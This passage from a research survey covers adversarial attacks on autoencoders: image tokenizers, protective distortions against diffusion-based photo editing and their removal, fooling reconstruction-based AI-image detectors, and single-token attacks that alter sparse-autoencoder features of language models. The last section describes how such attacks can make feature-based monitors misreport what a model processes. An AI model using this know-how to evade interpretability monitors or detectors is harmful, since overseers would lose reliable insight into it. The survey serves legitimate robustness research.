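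An attacker can avoid the problem by targeting the code before the replacement. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) maximised the distance between the original and attacked codes at that point. The attack, which changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, badly distorted the reconstructions from one tokenizer, TiTok, but left the subjects recognisable in those from another, FlexTok. However, it was about equally effective against classifiers built on either tokenizer.

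They then retrained the encoders to give attacked pictures the same codes as clean ones. They tested the retrained encoders by attacking the whole system, using labels and a substitute gradient for the replacement step. For the tokenizer UniTok, with an attack budget of 4 brightness levels, average accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 50%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 84% to 78%. Unlike the Hyperprior's robustness, this improvement held up under an attack that avoided the zero gradient.

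Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, adapted the same defence to medical scans and got the opposite result. They scored the reconstructions by how well a classifier could separate diseased from healthy cases, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranks every pair in the wrong order. Models with a retrained encoder, decoder or both scored between 0.86 and 1.00 against distortions computed for the original tokenizer. When the attacker targeted the retrained model directly, using a substitute gradient, the score dropped to about 0. The only partial exception was a tokenizer that rounds each number to fixed levels instead of using a learned codebook.

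Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the retrained models had only hidden their gradients. But their adaptive attack also used the correct labels, while the attack in their main comparison of defences did not. Label-based attacks had already pushed the scores of the undefended tokenizers to 0.013 or below at a quarter of the budget. The defences may therefore have given no protection against label-based attacks, whether or not they hid gradients.

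The amount of training probably explains much of the disagreement between the two teams. Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained on all of ImageNet and computed new attacks at every step. Loughzali and colleagues used 128 images per dataset and attacks computed in advance, so the encoder could learn to resist those distortions without becoming robust to new ones.

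## Autoencoders inside working systems

Most autoencoders in the early attack experiments were research models that reconstructed small pictures. Many people now use autoencoders unknowingly, because image generators such as Stable Diffusion encode a photograph with a VAE before editing it. Attacks on these systems test whether the early findings hold for larger pictures and for models built for other purposes. The attacker is often someone who distorts a photograph to protect it.

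### Protecting photographs from image generators

A latent diffusion model edits a photograph in three stages. The VAE's encoder turns the photograph into a latent code. The model adds noise to the code, and a second network, the denoiser, removes it step by step while following a text prompt. The VAE's decoder then turns the new code into a picture. If the encoder produces a wrong code, both later stages work from it.

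Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, used this weakness to protect photographs. Before the owner puts a photograph online, their tool, PhotoGuard, uses a targeted latent attack to find a distortion that gives it roughly the same code as a plain grey picture. Anyone who later tries to edit the photograph with the same generator starts from a code that contains little of the original. The distortion could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, which Salman and colleagues considered too little for a person to notice.

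A second version of PhotoGuard attacks the whole generator to turn the finished edit into a chosen picture. Computing the gradient through every denoising step would have needed more memory than the researchers' largest graphics card had, so they used only a few of the steps.

They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 60 edits. The table compares edits of the altered photographs with edits of the originals. FID measures how much two sets of pictures differ, and a structural similarity of 1 means two pictures are identical.

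| Added to the photograph | FID | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 83 | 0.75 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder only | 131 | 0.58 |
| PhotoGuard, whole generator | 168 | 0.50 |

Salman and colleagues chose random seeds that gave a realistic edit of the original photograph, which put every altered version at a disadvantage. The random-noise row shows roughly how much of the difference comes from this choice, and PhotoGuard did clearly more damage than random noise.

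The text prompt still affects the edited image after the encoder attack. When prompted to show two men at a wedding, Stable Diffusion still drew wedding suits on the protected photograph, though with visible flaws. The attack on the whole generator also kept the suits from appearing.

These distortions are fainter than those in the early MNIST attacks, probably in part because the photographs are larger. On a 512 by 512 pixel colour photograph, the cap allows a distortion with a Euclidean length of 56, but on an MNIST digit it would allow only 1.8. The comparison is loose because PhotoGuard only has to spoil an edit, while the early attackers wanted a good reconstruction of a particular picture.

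### Whether the encoder or the denoiser is the weak part

PhotoGuard did more damage when it attacked the whole generator, but that attack also passes through the encoder, so it doesn't show that the denoiser is easy to fool. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the encoder's vulnerability from the denoiser's. They examined PhotoGuard and two other protection tools, Mist and AdvDM. AdvDM is the most useful case here because it is designed to make the denoiser's predictions wrong.

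With all three tools, the latent code changed far more than the pixels did. After rescaling the two spaces to make them comparable, Xue and colleagues found that the largest change in the code could be 10 times the largest change in the pixels. This alone is weak evidence of a fragile encoder, because each number in the code depends on many pixels, and tiny changes to all of them can add up.

Their other experiments are more convincing. They decoded the attacked codes without running the denoiser, and the pictures already had the blur, odd colours or target pattern that appeared in the finished edits. Most of the damage was therefore an ordinary adversarial reconstruction. They also skipped the encoder and changed the latent code directly, and the denoiser's predictions remained reasonable even with a budget nearly 10 times the pixel budget.

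Because of this finding, Xue and colleagues could leave the denoiser's derivatives out of the search without weakening the protection. This halved the memory needed and doubled the speed.

Some diffusion models have no encoder and add and remove noise directly in the pixels. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, attacked three of these models and three latent diffusion models. The table shows how much the attack raised the FID of the edited pictures at two budgets and their LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, at the larger budget.

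| Model | Works on | FID, 4 levels | FID, 16 levels | LPIPS, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent code | +70 | +181 | +0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent code | +68 | +181 | +0.42 |
| Diffusion Transformer | Latent code | +36 | +89 | +0.26 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 0 | +1 | +0.05 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixels | +1 | +2 | +0.01 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | +2 | +1 | +0.06 |

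The gap is very large, but these models also differ in architecture and training data. The attacks on the pixel models might also have failed because the search was poor, as happened with DRAW. A denoiser receives fresh random noise at every step of the search, so its gradients are noisy.

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal representations of a pixel-space denoiser during an attack. The difference between the representations of the clean and attacked images grew in the middle of the network's later half, then shrank before the output. The paper suggests that shortcut connections from earlier, less affected layers suppress the distortion. If so, the denoiser's resistance to the attack is at least partly real.

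Lee and colleagues attacked image generators by adding distorted pictures to the training data. A generator with the standard VAE was easy to disrupt even when only a small share of the pictures were distorted, but the same generator resisted the attack when it used their retrained VAE. Together with the direct attacks on latent codes, this is good evidence that the encoder is the weaker part.

*VOID* (2026) compares Lipschitz constants for the mean and variance outputs of five VAE encoders and concludes that the mean output weakens protective distortions. The noise added at the start of an edit weakens them further. This result and the tenfold increase that Xue and colleagues found can both hold, because the two measures are different and an encoder can shrink most distortions while stretching a few.

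The protection method in *VOID* tries to increase the encoder's uncertainty and separately attacks the denoiser's guidance. Greater uncertainty scatters the latent codes, which may be useful to someone who only wants to ruin an edit, though it was no use to early attackers who wanted one particular reconstruction.

### How long the protection lasts

The owner of a photograph chooses a protective distortion once, but anyone who downloads the photograph can process it before editing or wait for a newer generator. Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, rotation or filters might remove PhotoGuard's effect. They proposed that developers build future generators to respond to existing distortions, because a purely technical method couldn't guarantee lasting protection.

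*JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports that ordinary JPEG compression could undo the encoder version of PhotoGuard. Edits of the compressed photographs kept the original subject and followed the prompt. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, including some of the distortion. Allowing a larger distortion helps it survive but also makes the photograph look noisy, as *DCT-Shield* (2025) points out.

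JPEG compression weakened PhotoGuard much less in Xue and Chen's tests. PhotoGuard raised the FID of the edited pictures from 166 to 375, and compression lowered it only to 359. The compression settings may have been different. The two tests also measured success differently, and an edit can keep its subject but have enough flaws to score badly on FID.

Diffusion models remove protective distortions more reliably. A purifier adds enough noise to a photograph to mask the distortion, then removes both together. AdvDM had raised the FID from 166 to 297, and Xue and Chen's purifier, which works directly on pixels, brought it down to 161. A purifier based on a latent diffusion model failed, and with PhotoGuard it raised the FID from 375 to 385. This fits the evidence about the encoder, because a latent purifier must encode the distorted photograph before cleaning it.

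*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary image-to-image models with a simple text prompt as purifiers. Across eight case studies and six protection schemes, these models removed the protective distortions and worked better than earlier specialised methods.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* notes that switching to another version of the VAE is an alternative to cleaning the photograph. A single repaired encoder could work against several protection tools. *CAT* (2025) examined nine such tools on four face photographs and found that all of them distorted the latent code.

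Some newer protections do better against purification. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) applies the same distortion to many photographs and reports that it stayed highly effective after diffusion-based purification. Yang and colleagues attacked the purifier, leaving fine distortions in the cleaned photograph that damaged models fine-tuned on it, but they considered it infeasible to change the photograph's large-scale structure.

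Other recent work looks beyond the latent code. *SPIN* (2026) describes a method that distorts a photograph to push the generator's predicted edit away from the edit it would make to the clean version. On two image editors, the method beat those it was compared with on all six measures, even with editing instructions not used to make the distortion. *PREEMPT* (2026) finds that methods that protect a photograph similarly after one edit can differ after several.

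These methods still have to face attackers who know how they work and adapt to them. In most of the tests, the owner also knew which generator the attacker would use.

Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested protection without that knowledge. They used the open model FLUX.2 Klein to calculate distortions for 148 photographs, capped at 16 brightness levels. Their version of PhotoGuard's encoder attack pushed each photograph's code away from the original's instead of towards that of a grey picture. They then sent the protected photographs to three commercial editors and used another AI model to judge whether the edits had failed.

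The encoder attack worked on the open model but stopped only 12.8% of the edits by GPT-Image, 5.4% by Gemini and 2.0% by Grok. These figures may include edits that would have failed without the attack, because some of the results were high-quality pictures that didn't follow the instruction.

The test shows that distortions made for one generator give little protection against these three. It doesn't show that the commercial editors contain more robust encoders, because outsiders don't know their architecture or even whether they use a VAE. Nasery and colleagues' own method, which doesn't depend on an autoencoder, gets much better results by making the editors' content filters refuse the photograph, with success rates of 88.5% to 100%.

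### Detectors that measure reconstruction error

Some detectors use an image generator's autoencoder to recognise its pictures. A latent diffusion model makes a picture by decoding a latent code, so its autoencoder can usually rebuild that picture well. A camera photograph did not come from the decoder, and the autoencoder tends to rebuild it less accurately. These detectors therefore treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that a picture is AI-generated.

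In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer tested three such detectors. AEROBLADE measures the perceptual distance between a picture and its reconstruction. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error for a blurred copy to focus on fine detail. RDD also compares the picture with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated pictures harder to reconstruct but has little effect on photographs.

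The test set had 100 real photographs and 300 pictures from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The full version of each detector ran three autoencoders and used the lowest reconstruction error. The researchers altered only the generated pictures, using two untargeted attacks that raised this error until the detector classified the pictures as photographs. One was a latent attack, and the other compared each picture directly with its reconstruction.

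A detector's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random photograph, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below when the attack could change each pixel by 3 or 4 brightness levels out of 255. RDD held up slightly better than the others.

The attack on the reconstruction error did more damage than the latent attack, but it was easier to see. At a budget of 3 levels, the perceptual distance from the original pictures was about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the latent attack. Distortions made for one autoencoder also worked against the others. Heavier JPEG compression or blurring did not restore the detectors' performance, partly because it made them worse at recognising unaltered generated pictures too.

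Demchenko and colleagues attribute the failure to attacked pictures leaving the data manifold, the region of realistic pictures that the autoencoder has learned to represent. The decoder can't rebuild them accurately, so the error rises. An optional part of RDD, which checks how well a diffusion model can denoise the picture's latent code, provides some support for this. It became better at spotting generated pictures as the distortion grew, but mostly with the latent attack, so the explanation fits the other attack less well.

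These detectors have another problem that even a perfectly robust encoder would not solve. If an autoencoder ignored the distortion and rebuilt the clean picture exactly, the detector would still compare this reconstruction with the distorted input, so the reconstruction error would equal the distortion. Random noise can raise the error in the same way, although the attacks reduced detection more for the same perceptual change. Retraining the encoder as Lee and colleagues did would therefore not necessarily fix the detector.

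Fooling the detector only requires raising one number, which is closer to flipping a classifier's label than to replacing a whole picture. So a distortion of 3 levels may be too small to replace a picture, even though it fools the detector. The attack is also easier because the autoencoders of open generators are public. Anyone who makes a picture with an open generator can attack the same autoencoder the detector relies on. Distortions may work less well on pictures from a proprietary generator.

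### Learned image compression

Learned image codecs are the closest real systems to the sender and receiver that Kos and colleagues described. The sender's codec rounds the latent code and stores it as a compact file, and the receiver's decoder rebuilds the photograph from that file.

Räber and colleagues' codec experiments give only indirect evidence about whether an attacker could choose what the receiver sees. The researchers tried to damage the decoded photograph or change its label, but didn't try to replace it with a particular image.

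Making the reconstruction show an entirely different picture is probably harder with a codec than with a small VAE, because a codec preserves much more of its input. When the file is large, the reconstruction is almost an exact copy, so a distorted picture of a kitten should still show the kitten, with the same distortion, if the codec handles unusual pictures as well as ordinary ones. An attack may be easier when the file is very small, because the decoder then has to fill in detail that the file doesn't contain.

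An untargeted attacker could also try to make a codec's compressed files larger. Codecs save space by using fewer bits for common code values and more for rare ones, so a distortion that produces many rare values would increase the file size even if the reconstruction still looked normal.

### Sparse autoencoders and the features of language models

A sparse autoencoder doesn't reconstruct pictures. Its input is a list of numbers from inside a language model, the activations at one layer while the model processes a text. The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every number is zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

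$$z=\phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Researchers call these entries features, and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, they may label a feature "sport" if it is active mainly in texts about sport. They hope to use such features to monitor what a language model is processing, so it matters whether a small change to the text can alter them.

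Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on two sizes of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3 8B. The attacker could replace or add a single token (a word or part of a word) in texts that were usually 5 to 30 tokens long. To search for the token, they adapted an existing method for attacking language models to target the sparse autoencoder's features. They used 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each combination of dataset, language model and sparse autoencoder.

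The overlap between two texts is the share of their most active features that they have in common. The main results come from a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B.

- In untargeted attacks, one token reduced the overlap between the original and the altered text to about 20–30%.
- In targeted attacks, one token nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text.
- In attacks on individual features, more than 60% of the selected features could change, and the attacker could switch off about 90%.

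Attacks consistently failed to activate the features that had been least active for the original text. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead features, which no text can activate.

To find out whether the language model itself had changed, the researchers trained linear classifiers on its activations. Each classifier detected one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. Each was at least 90% accurate on the original texts, and the attacks raised the share of missed cases by at most 4.5 percentage points. They also read the model's summaries of the texts. The wording sometimes changed, but the new token rarely had any visible influence.

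In the image attacks, the attacker wants the output to change. Here, the features change while the language model's behaviour stays much the same, so a monitor based on the features could misreport what the model is doing.

Different features can produce nearly the same reconstruction because a sparse autoencoder has many more features than there are numbers in the activations. Suppose the activations are two numbers, and three features point right, up and diagonally. The activations (1, 1) can be the sum of the "right" and "up" features, or the "diagonal" feature alone at a strength of 1.41. A slight change in the activations might switch the code from one description to the other. All the active features would be different, but the decoder would return almost the same activations. An image decoder turns such a large change in the code into a visibly different picture only if it uses the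 changed parts of the code.

The evidence that the language model stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that the features changed. A classifier for one broad property can give the same answer even if the activations have changed a lot, just as a digit classifier can keep its label when the latent code moves. Changing one token in a headline of 5 to 10 tokens can also change its meaning, so some of the changes in the features may be correct.

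The overlap score has a weakness too, because it gives equal weight to every feature above the cut-off. A feature that drops just below the cut-off counts as lost, even if its strength has hardly changed. This weakness can't explain all the results, since the attacks also switched off features that had been among the most active.

Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by replacing one word with a synonym. The overlap with the original text's most active features fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model, although none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. An attack can change considerably more of the most active features than this ordinary rewording does. The best targeted attacks produced an overlap with an unrelated text only about 15 percentage points below the overlap after a synonym replacement.

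Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that sparse autoencoder features can be unreliable even without an attacker. They used language models to write new texts similar to those that activate a given feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Many features with a clear interpretation often failed to activate. Human reviewers confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals. Across seven sparse autoencoder variants, features were less reliable on average in larger autoencoders.

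This is consistent with the synonym test, in which the tracked features remained stable. Li and colleagues changed one word and tracked features at the extremes of activity, while Tian and colleagues wrote whole new texts. A feature can remain stable when a word is replaced with a synonym and still fail to activate on many other texts that fit its label.

Sparse autoencoders may still make a language model harder to attack when built into it. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced a running model's activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and attempts to make the model produce harmful answers succeeded less often. This result concerns the model's answers, so the features could still be an unreliable description of what the model is processing.
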